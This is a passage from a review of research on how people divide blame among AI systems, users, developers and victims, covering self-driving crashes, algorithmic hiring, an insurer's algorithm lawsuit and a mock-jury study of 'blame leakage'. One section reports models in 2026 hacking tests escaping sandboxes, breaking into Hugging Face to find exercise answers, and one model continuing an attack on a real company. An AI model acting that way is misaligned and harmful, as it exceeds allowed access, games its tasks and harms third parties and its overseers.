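The human got more blame in both roles, so the gap can't be due only to a human's duty to supervise the machine. Part of the gap also seems to come from leniency towards the machine. A machine's blame rating was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was human than when its partner was another machine, but a human's rating was roughly the same with either kind of partner. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they weren't being lenient because they thought the machine was a worse driver.

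The gap ran in the same direction each time, but its size varied a great deal. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 in a later study of 375 people and under 3 in the largest study, of 2,000 people. It was also small, about 4 points, when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and Levine suggest that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers and that federal safety rules may therefore be necessary. A difference of 3 points is weak evidence for that prediction, and a jury has since put part of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla.

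*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found what looks like the opposite, that participants overall blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. In two studies, 198 and 317 people read several stories about a car that crashed because of its driver's mistake. The driver was either a human or a machine, and the two never shared control.

Participants also blamed both human and machine drivers less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. A novel situation might require a car to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed the machine more than the human in novel and complex situations, but the difference in simple situations was inconclusive.

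High expectations of machines don't explain this, because participants thought a machine was slightly more likely than a human to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard before letting them drive. People who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which fits that explanation, but trust accounted for under 3% of the variation in blame.

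A third result is that people blame those who break a norm more than those who do not, to the same extent for humans and machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found this in three studies with 628 people in total. The studies used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and either could break a norm. In the last study, the more participants blamed either one, the less they blamed the other.

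### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In practice, people often know that something went wrong before they know who was at fault. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of this situation, with 1,801 participants. In the scenario, a two-member team at a bank handles loan applications, and an investigation finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants moved a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, a human and either an AI system or a second human.

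People judging someone else's team rated the human's share of responsibility at about 65 out of 100 when the partner was an AI, compared with 51 to 55 when the partner was human. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or put the wrong file numbers on applications. Participants who imagined being on the team themselves also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. In the first study, they rated their own share at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one, so they still held the AI slightly more responsible than themselves.

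Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the human was freer to decide than the AI, and in the second study this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI partner raised the human's responsibility. The amount of mind they perceived in the partner did not help explain the result. The evidence on autonomy is only suggestive because participants rated it after dividing responsibility and on similar sliders, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI's freedom to match the answer they had just given.

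### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the designs are side by side.

| Study | Relation between human and machine | What participants knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | User instructs AI | The AI alone chose the crime | More blame on the AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | One orders the crime, the other commits it | Both took part in the crime | More blame on the human |
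| Awad and Levine | Share control of a car | One driver made a mistake | More blame on that driver |
| Awad and Levine | Share control of a car | Both made mistakes | More blame on the human |
| Franklin and colleagues | Each drives alone | The driver made a mistake | More blame on a machine than on a human |
| Meier and colleagues | Act independently | Who broke a norm | More blame on whoever broke it |
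| Nyilasy and colleagues | Work as a team | The team made a mistake | More responsibility on a human with an AI partner |

What people know about who was at fault best explains how they divide blame. When only one party did wrong, people blame that party, and they are little more lenient if it is a machine. When both did wrong, or either might have, people tend to blame the human more. Differences in what participants knew also explain why the bank studies and the loan studies seem to conflict. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues left participants to guess how much freedom the AI had, and participants guessed that it had less than a person.

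The studies also make different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine with a human driving a different car, while Awad and Levine compared a machine with the human in the same car. A machine could get more blame than a human would have got alone and still get less than its human partner. But this doesn't fully reconcile their results, because when Awad and Levine's second study included cars with a single driver, the human and the machine got the same rating, 76, for failing to swerve. The difficulty of the situation may matter, since failing to swerve was a simple mistake and Franklin and colleagues found the clearest difference in harder cases.

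Meier and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with people's leniency towards machines that share control. One plausible reason for the difference is that the human and machine in their study acted independently. People may hold someone who shares control of a car responsible for whatever the car does, even when the machine was supposed to be the back-up, but not hold someone responsible for a machine that acts alongside them.

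The response format also affects how people divide blame. Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider with the human at one end and the AI at the other, so any responsibility that participants withheld from the AI went to the human. Participants could not blame the bank that paired an employee with the AI, or the company that built it. Awad and Levine's participants rated the human and the machine separately, and the machine's blame fell but the human's did not clearly rise. A study that used both formats with the same ambiguous mistake, and listed the developer as an option, would show how much of the human's extra responsibility comes from the slider.

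### Punishment and credit

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* used real money to test how harshly people treat someone who relied on AI. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that favoured one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish someone for their choice, and each point spent took three from that person.

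Participants spent 5.41 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent about a fifth less if the chooser had followed selfish advice, with an average of 4.33 points when the advice came from an AI and 4.35 when it came from a human. Choosers who ignored advice to be generous received harsher punishment, again with no significant difference between AI and human advice.

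The same participants rated AI advisers as slightly less responsible than human ones, but the difference may have been too small for them to pay to act on it. They could punish only the chooser, which may also have led them to ignore the adviser. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would have punished GPT-4's developer if they had been able to.

Comparing credit with blame also shows how much of an AI's work people attribute to its user. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues made this comparison in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 participants, repeated in the US, the UK, China and Singapore. Participants judged a user who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model trained further on the user's own past writing, or without AI. They generally gave users more credit for good work from the personalised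 model than from the standard one, presumably because more of the user's own effort had gone into it.

Unlike credit, blame for harmful content did not differ significantly according to whether the model was personalised, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. UK participants blamed users who had used a model, personalised or not, more than users who had not used one. A user who contributes little to an AI's output may therefore lose credit for good output but still be blamed for bad output.

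### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the human nearest an automated system, who takes most of the blame for its failures despite having had too little control to deserve it. Just as a car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) provides the most direct evidence, because it concerns crashes that drivers could not reasonably have avoided. People who supervise an automated car for long periods tend to lose track of the road because they pick up a phone or their minds wander. They need time to regain awareness, and a sudden failure may not leave enough. Under the Path Model, someone who could not have prevented an accident should not receive blame for it. Participants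 who blame such a driver may be judging the driver by the duty to take over, without considering whether anyone could have fulfilled it.

News coverage has sometimes followed the same pattern. In the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, both the driver and the car failed to notice a lorry. Awad and Levine note that a rumour spread afterwards that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

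The experiments on shared control only partly fit the idea. Awad and Levine's participants were lenient towards a machine with a human partner, as the metaphor suggests, but they did not shift the machine's share of the blame to the human, who had also made a real mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues' results fit better, since participants held the human more responsible without any evidence of wrongdoing. However, on the slider they used, any blame taken off the machine had to go to the human.

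Passengers in fully automated cars look like another example. They had no control over the car, but participants in Awad and colleagues' study still rated their blame for a crash at about 30 out of 100. However, the makers of ordinary cars were rated between 18 and 36 when a human driver caused the crash, so ratings of this size may mean only that people hesitate to answer zero.

Carro and Lagnado's results mostly count against the idea that people put undue blame on the nearest human. The user who ordered a hack deserved the blame he got, and the user who made an innocent request got less blame than the AI. When participants also learned that the developer had tested too little, they blamed the developer most and blamed the user less. In most of the studies that found extra blame on the human, participants learned nothing about how the company had designed or tested its system. People may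 blame the nearest human partly because that is the only human whose conduct they know about.

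## When do people blame the company, and can it hide behind its AI?

People tend to blame the company most when it both built the AI system and was running it. Using AI tends to raise the blame on a company when the AI takes over a task from a customer, such as driving, and to lower it somewhat when the AI takes over from one of the company's own employees, such as a recruiter.

### Break-ins during testing

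Most of the experiments so far included a user or driver whom people could blame. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed harms that involved no customer, because the companies were testing their own models.

In July, OpenAI gave several models hacking exercises with reduced safeguards and supposedly no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in the company's systems to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to exercises they could not solve. OpenAI called this evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. But it said the leaders who handled a related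 security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm helping with the tests, left them connected. One model realised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, while another stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't pursue the goals its developer intends. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

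OpenAI emphasised the models' behaviour more than Anthropic did, but neither company could easily shift the blame to its AI. A hospital that buys a faulty system can blame the supplier, but OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models themselves and chosen to test them without the usual safeguards.

In August 2026, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible for incidents of this kind, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI system. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems were breached, while 14% didn't know. Every age group chose the company that built the AI at about the same rate, but 21% of people over 65 chose the researchers or engineers, compared with 10–14% in younger age groups.

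The list of answers may have increased the company's share, because YouGov apparently did not let people choose the AI system itself (the percentages add up to 99). The question also treated the builder and the deployer as one company, which does not fit every case. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet. The poll doesn't show whether Britons would have blamed Anthropic or the institute for that.

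YouGov also asked how to prevent such incidents, and 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems, 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, 42% wanted independent audits before deployment and 24% favoured self-regulation. More people supported liability than named the company as most responsible, so some people seem to want companies held liable even when they think someone else is more to blame.

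Other surveys ask about preventing harm or predicting liability rather than about blame. Opinium surveyed 2,040 UK adults in February 2026 about what technology companies, governments and regulators should do to prevent harm from AI-generated content, such as sexual images made without consent. Someone might want regulators to prevent such images and still blame the company whose system produced them. In a consumer survey reported by The Shop, a trade magazine, the most common answer was that the maker of the software or hardware would be liable for a self-driving crash. But who people expect to be liable may differ from who they think should be.

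### Who should pay

*Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the earlier finding that people expect developers to pay more than users. The study surveyed 572 people about legal damages in 37 stories. The amounts varied widely between stories and depended partly on how morally wrong the event seemed and whether it had victims.

Companies' greater wealth may be one reason participants charged developers more, but older research on juries suggests it isn't the only one. In an experiment published in 1989, Valerie Hans and David Ermann had people read about workers harmed by toxic waste while working for either a man named Jones or the Jones Corporation. The employer behaved identically in both versions, but participants judged the corporation more reckless and wanted it to pay more.

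Hans later interviewed jurors from lawsuits against businesses. They tended to expect more of a company because it had more knowledge and resources to avoid harm. Many were also suspicious of people who sue, so hostility to business doesn't fully explain their views. In terms of the Path Model of Blame, they saw the company as having a stronger obligation and a greater capacity to prevent the harm. The same reasoning applies easily to an AI developer, which can test its system before any user sees it.

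### Crashes that the company did not cause

People sometimes hold the maker of a self-driving car responsible even when another driver caused the crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, cites an independent engineering consultant who concluded that no prudent human driver could have steered the robotaxi clear of her. De Freitas argues that people still tend to blame the AI first.

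De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that people held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than the maker of an ordinary car when neither car was at fault. The self-driving car drew their attention, so they were more likely to imagine how it could have avoided the crash or reduced the damage. This may be reasonable, because a computer may react faster than a person. But if people compare a self-driving car with a perfect driver and an ordinary car with an average driver, they can blame the self-driving car's maker more even when both cars perform equally well.

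The Cruise case is weaker evidence than these experiments. After the collision, the robotaxi dragged the woman 20 feet, and Cruise left this out of its first report to regulators. Some of the anger at Cruise may therefore have been about the dragging or the omission, and people could reasonably blame the company for either.

Studies of other crashes also find that people put substantial blame on manufacturers. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants judged crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) reports a similar result for cars that a human supervises. That result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Awad and colleagues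 that people blame the human more when both the human and the car make mistakes. However, Awad and colleagues did expect public concern about crashes in which a car overrides someone who is driving safely.

Professional judges may share this tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rachlinski and Wistrich, trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one, and treated the injuries it caused as more serious.

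### When an algorithm softens the reaction

People can also be more lenient when an algorithm causes the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, with more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the US. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. In one experiment with over 150 Norwegian tech workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by a human.

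Bigman and colleagues found that participants were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated. But companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. Participants were also more outraged by a biased algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. An algorithm may therefore protect a company less once people learn something damning about its makers.

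Later work casts doubt on Bigman and colleagues' explanation that algorithms seem to lack prejudiced motives. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The work was a conference poster with fewer participants than the original studies, but the two teams share an author and study the same kind of wrong. People's views of an algorithm's motives may depend on details of the story, and if so, a company can't rely on people being lenient.

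Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found in *When Algorithms Fail* that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after a harmful mistake if an algorithm had made it rather than a person, because they saw the algorithm as having less agency and therefore less responsibility. This difference shrank if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, performed a subjective task or interacted with customers. Most chatbots fit that description, so a company probably gets less protection when its chatbot gives bad advice than when its billing software miscalculates a total.

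### Why the two sets of results differ

| Study | Harm | Human alternative to the AI | Reaction to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas | Crash caused by another driver | Someone driving an ordinary car | Harsher |
| Bigman and colleagues | Discrimination in hiring | Someone hiring for the company | Milder |
| Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi | Harmful mistake by a brand | Someone working for the brand | Milder |

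One likely reason for the difference is whose work the AI took over. The driver of an ordinary car is usually a customer, who gets the blame for bad driving. When the car drives itself, the company takes over the customer's job, and people expect the company to answer for the driving. In hiring, the company was already responsible for its recruiter's decisions. Replacing the recruiter with an algorithm gives the company no new responsibility, but it removes the person whose prejudice would have made people angry.

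Blame also depends on the kind of harm, since motives matter more in discrimination than in a car crash. Other experiments comparing the same acts by humans and machines found that people judged machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness. Differences in perceived intention explained most of the harsher judgments of humans, but not the harsher judgments of machines.

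These explanations are hard to separate because the studies that found harsher reactions involved crashes, while those that found milder ones involved a company's own staff. A better test would compare a taxi company whose employee hits a pedestrian with one whose robotaxi does. The robotaxi company should get more blame if people are harsher on machines that physically hurt someone, but not if blame depends on whose work the AI took over.

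### Does blaming the algorithm shield the company?

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows why people dispute when a company is to blame for harm involving its AI. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm it used, nH Predict, systematically denied post-hospital care that physicians had approved. They said UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still in progress in April 2026, when *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discussed it.

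The families based the 90% figure on how often appeals overturned denials, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The error rate among all denials could therefore be much lower, but mistaken denials could still harm many people who never appealed.

Social scientists have mostly treated blaming a machine as scapegoating, in which people blame a less powerful or less culpable target and so protect someone more powerful. An insurer that says "the algorithm decided" diverts attention from the executives who bought the algorithm and decided how staff should use it. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and can't make amends. But they argue that dismissing people's blame as irrational loses useful information about what went wrong.

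Killoran and Park divide complaints about AI into three types. Some come from ignorance, such as "I don't know how it works", which suggests that the company failed to explain the system. Others are about diminished control, such as a doctor's complaint that she could not overrule the system, which suggests that the company gave the AI too much authority. The third type is condemnation of something the system did that people think nobody should allow. They want institutions to use these complaints to find the designers, managers or regulators whose decisions led to the harm.

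This is a reasonable way to begin an investigation, but Killoran and Park don't test whether it leads investigators to the right people. Someone who says they don't understand a system may not have read a clear explanation. The experiments also suggest that public blame can mislead investigators. Regulators who followed it might spend too much time on crashes that a self-driving car did not cause and too little on discrimination by hiring software.

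How much people blame an AI may be an especially poor guide to how unfair or harmful they think its decision was. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people blamed designers and users more when an algorithm's decision seemed unfair or harmful, but blamed the AI about the same. How much people blamed the AI depended instead on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all. An investigator would therefore learn more by asking people how much they blame the designers than how much they blame the algorithm.

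It is also unclear how often blaming the AI protects the company. In Joo's experiments, participants shifted blame from the company to the AI only when they had to divide a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer heavily once they knew it had tested too little. An AI system therefore seems most likely to protect a company when people know nothing about what the company did.

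UnitedHealth's defence is nearly the reverse of scapegoating its algorithm, nH Predict. The families say the algorithm made the decisions, while the company says humans did. The families have good reason to stress the algorithm's role, because it would be wrong for the company to leave medical decisions to a tool it knew was unreliable. UnitedHealth chose to use the algorithm, so blaming it would implicate the company and gain it little. Saying "the AI did it" may still work in a press statement, although some laws now stop defendants from arguing this in court.

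A company can also try to shift blame to its users. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" leave users to catch errors that the product's confident tone makes easy to miss. Their essay doesn't test whether such warnings change whom people blame, but some evidence suggests that a product's design can. *The Illusion of Control*, from the American Council on Science and Health, describes research in which people blamed the manufacturer and the AI less, and the human operator more, if the system had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the operator.

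## Where does the blame go when the AI system cannot bear it?

When people can no longer blame an AI system, they often move at least part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. The evidence comes from the mock-jury experiment that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026. Their 199 participants divided the fault for invented harms twice, first with the AI system among the parties and then without it. Real verdicts can't show this shift, because real jurors never have the option of blaming the AI system.

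### How fault becomes money

Each invented lawsuit concerned a loss of $100,000. American states apply different rules to the jury's percentages, so who pays also depends on the state.

Some of these rules deal with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, victims lose only the share of the award that matches their fault, so a victim who is 1% at fault can still recover $99,000 of a $100,000 award. Under contributory negligence, the same victim recovers nothing. Most states use a compromise in which victims lose the whole award only if their fault reaches a threshold. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in June 2026, lists ten states with a threshold of 50% and 25 with one of 51%. Four states and the District of Columbia still use contributory negligence. In The Wall Street Journal's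 *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom describes the objection to thresholds as a "knife-edge problem", because a tiny difference in fault can cost a victim the entire award.

Other rules apply when there are several defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if one has no money, the victim bears the loss of that share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, even one only 1% at fault. Some states apply the joint and several rule only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, such as 51%. *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a guide to American law from the American Law Institute, sets out five systems for dividing liability among defendants.

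The choice of rules can matter more than the jury's percentages, for example when the victim is 10% at fault, the deployer 20% and the user 70%, but the user has no money.

| Rule for the victim's fault | Rule for the defendants | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Proportionate liability | $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Either | $0 |

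### Fault on the AI system

Each participant judged two of four stories, which produced 398 records, one for each participant and story.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them with AI. A scammer uses a recording to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet plan, which a friend passed on to him, and the friend's own advice to fast. The fasting damages his kidneys.
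- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The author loses his book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

Participants first learned that an act counts as legal fault if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

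36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. They did so in 40% of records for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the manuscript and data-loss stories so that the deployer contributed to the harm, but the AI system also did more damage in those stories. In the other two, its diet plan was safe and the scammer may not have used its recording. The difference therefore doesn't show that people blame an AI system more when its deployer is at fault.

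Some participants held the AI system to the same standard of care as a person. One gave it 40% of the fault for the data loss and wrote that "the fault is equally spread due to the lack of care".

### Measuring blame leakage

Participants then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and they divided the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. They could see their earlier answers, so they were not misremembering them. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share goes to the victim or the user instead of to the deployer.

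Participants P167, P099 and P033 first gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI and 15% to the AI system. Their second answers were quite different.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage if the deployer should absorb everything | Leakage if everyone should be scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
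| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

The two leakage columns use different baselines. The first assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI system's whole share, as P167 decided. Leakage is then the increase in the victim's share plus the increase in the user's:

absolute leakage = (victim's new share − old share) + (user's new share − old share)

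For P033, this is (25 − 10) + (45 − 35) = 25 points. That is more than the 15 points the AI system had, because P033 also took 10 points off the deployer.

The second baseline assumes that the three remaining parties should keep the same proportions as before. If the AI system's share was *a*, each party's old share is multiplied by 100 / (100 − *a*), which here is 100/85. The victim's 10 becomes 11.8, the deployer's 40 becomes 47.1 and the user's 35 becomes 41.2. Leakage is how far the victim and user together exceed these scaled shares:

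proportional leakage = (victim's new share − scaled share) + (user's new share − scaled share)

For P033, this is (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points. P099's answers match the scaled shares almost exactly, so the result is zero. P167's result is negative because the deployer got more than its scaled share.

Nguyen and colleagues applied both baselines to the records in which the AI system had received some fault. They ignored increases of up to one point or a tenth of the AI system's original share, whichever was larger.

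| Who received the leaked blame | Deployer should absorb everything | Everyone should be scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The second column has two fewer records because two participants had given the AI system all the fault, so the other parties had no shares to scale up. Most of the gap between 73% and 27% comes from people like P099, who divided the missing points among the other parties without changing those parties' relative shares. At least 43 of the 71 records count as leakage only on the first baseline.

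### Which figure to believe

The 73% figure is relevant if a company should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. Nguyen and colleagues use this employer standard as a reference point without fully endorsing it. When a defendant can't pay, American courts more commonly scale up the other parties' shares. In a California case, two remaining parties with shares of 10% and 40% ended up with 20% and 80%.

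The 27% figure better measures whether removing the AI system changed people's opinions of the other parties. But scaling up can also hide a large shift. The mock juror quoted earlier who gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the data loss also wrote that they would not blame the company separately. If a deployer starts with 0% of the blame, scaling up leaves it at 0% and moves the AI system's entire share to the victim and the user, but none of that shift counts as leakage.

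Even the 27% may overstate the effect, because no group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list. P033 may simply have thought again about the author, who had forgotten his publisher's advice to share the manuscript through a view-only link. In nearly 300 records, people initially gave the AI system no fault, so changes in those records would give a rough idea of how often people revise their answers when they have nothing to reassign.

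The figure is also imprecise, since with only 95 records, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18% to 36%, and some participants contributed two records. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Real juries are more varied, and their members discuss the case before deciding.

Leakage to the victim depends especially on the stories, because each one gave participants a reason to blame the victim. The man with the kidney condition ignored a warning to consult a doctor, and the owner of the lost records ignored two emails recommending backups. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the stories to imply that the victim was between 10% and 50% at fault. The experiment therefore can't show how often blame would leak to a victim who did nothing wrong, as may be the case for a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

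### Do jurors change their findings to get a payment?

Jurors who know how their percentages affect payment might adjust them to reach a result they like. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught participants how courts would use their answers, then asked them to divide the fault a third time. A third of participants learned comparative negligence and proportionate liability, under which one percentage point makes little difference. The rest learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability. As participants entered their percentages, an on-screen calculator showed what the victim could collect.

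Few participants crossed a threshold. Those who had learned a threshold rule did so in 10 of 258 records, nine times in the victim's favour. Participants in the comparison group crossed a threshold they had not been told about in 3 of 131 records. Across the four threshold rules combined, learning a rule raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a significant effect separately, and the estimates ranged from 0.6 points for joint and several liability to 6.8 points for the version with a 51% threshold.

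Participants who explained why they moved a share of fault across a threshold gave reasons other than the rule or the victim's payment. One who had put 20% of the fault on the author lowered it to zero under contributory negligence, explaining that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold for collecting everything from the deployer. This participant assumed the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. A third lowered the share of the man who lost his data from 50% to 49% and called this "a small adjustment". The change would have entitled him to $51,000 instead of nothing.

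Stopping exactly at a threshold suggests that some of these participants were thinking about the payment. They had a reason not to admit it, because the 30% of explanations judged most persuasive each earned a $1 bonus. But there were too few crossings to show how common this motive is, and some participants may have changed their minds about the facts.

Earlier research found larger effects. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, showed 84 mock juries a four-hour trial about a teenager who suffered brain damage in a collision with a food company's truck. Some juries knew that she would get nothing if she was more than 50% at fault. These juries put an average of 44% of the fault on the defendants, while juries that did not know put 34% on them. Of the jurors who knew the rule, 38% agreed that it had influenced them.

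Real verdicts show a similar pattern. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, examined 823 jury findings. In states where victims more than 50% at fault recover nothing, juries put them above that level in 7.6% of cases, against 21.9% in states without such a threshold. This may be partly because people with weak claims don't sue where they would get nothing. But that wouldn't easily explain why findings of 40–49% fault were more common in the states with a threshold (19.5% against 12.1%).

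Timing is one likely reason for the difference. Leibman and colleagues told juries about the rule before they reached a verdict, whereas Nguyen and colleagues told participants after they had written down two sets of answers. People may be reluctant to change an answer they can see on the screen. Many participants also started too far from the threshold for a small change to matter. In the stories used to test contributory negligence, participants put the victim's fault between 1% and 20% in only 23% of records. The weak effect is therefore poor evidence that real jurors ignore the consequences of their findings.

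### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators apply joint and several liability to people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The rule would cover unintended harms that two or more parties caused and courts can't divide into separate injuries. Its main benefit would be to protect victims when jurors shift the AI system's share of the blame to a user who can't afford to pay.

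In the leaked manuscript example, suppose the editor has no money and the court reduces the author's award by the author's own share of the fault.

| Participant whose shares the court uses | Author receives under proportionate liability | Author receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| P167, who gave the AI system's share to the deployer | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P033, who moved blame to the author and editor | $30,000 | $75,000 |

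On P033's figures, the proposal would more than double the author's compensation. But he would still get $15,000 less than on P167's figures, because P033 put 15 more points of fault on him. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't help when blame leaks only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 records on the first baseline. It would help only partly in the 17 records where both the victim and the user gained blame. The victim also gets no protection if jurors blame the AI system but don't find the deployer even slightly at fault.

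Nguyen and colleagues also argue that jurors are unlikely to blame an innocent company just so that the victim gets paid. In 58 records from participants who learned about joint and several liability, the deployer's share had been zero, and it rose in only two. This is somewhat reassuring, but the confidence interval for that rule's effect allows an increase of up to 7.5 percentage points in findings against the deployer. Participants were not told which defendants could pay. In a real trial, jurors may guess that an AI company has more money than its user, and they may sympathise more with a victim they have met.

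The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a company with 1% of the fault can end up paying almost everything. States have moved away from the rule partly for this reason. Florida Bar Journal's *Joint and Several Liability in Florida* reports that Florida largely abolished it in 2006, completing a trend that began about 20 years earlier. But Nguyen and colleagues note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit defendants to their own shares, keep joint liability for some toxic spills. They also point to the EU's new product liability directive. They accept that their proposal could slow innovation by smaller AI companies, but think stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm would outweigh this drawback.

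Courts could address this more directly by instructing jurors to count the AI system's conduct as the deployer's, much as they combine the fault of employees and employers. This could reduce the blame that shifts to victims as well as users. However, it could also make companies pay even when they had taken reasonable care, which Nguyen and colleagues do not propose. Researchers could repeat the experiment, giving some jurors that instruction and another group a list that still includes the AI system. This would show how much of the shift the instruction prevents.

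## Is there a responsibility gap?

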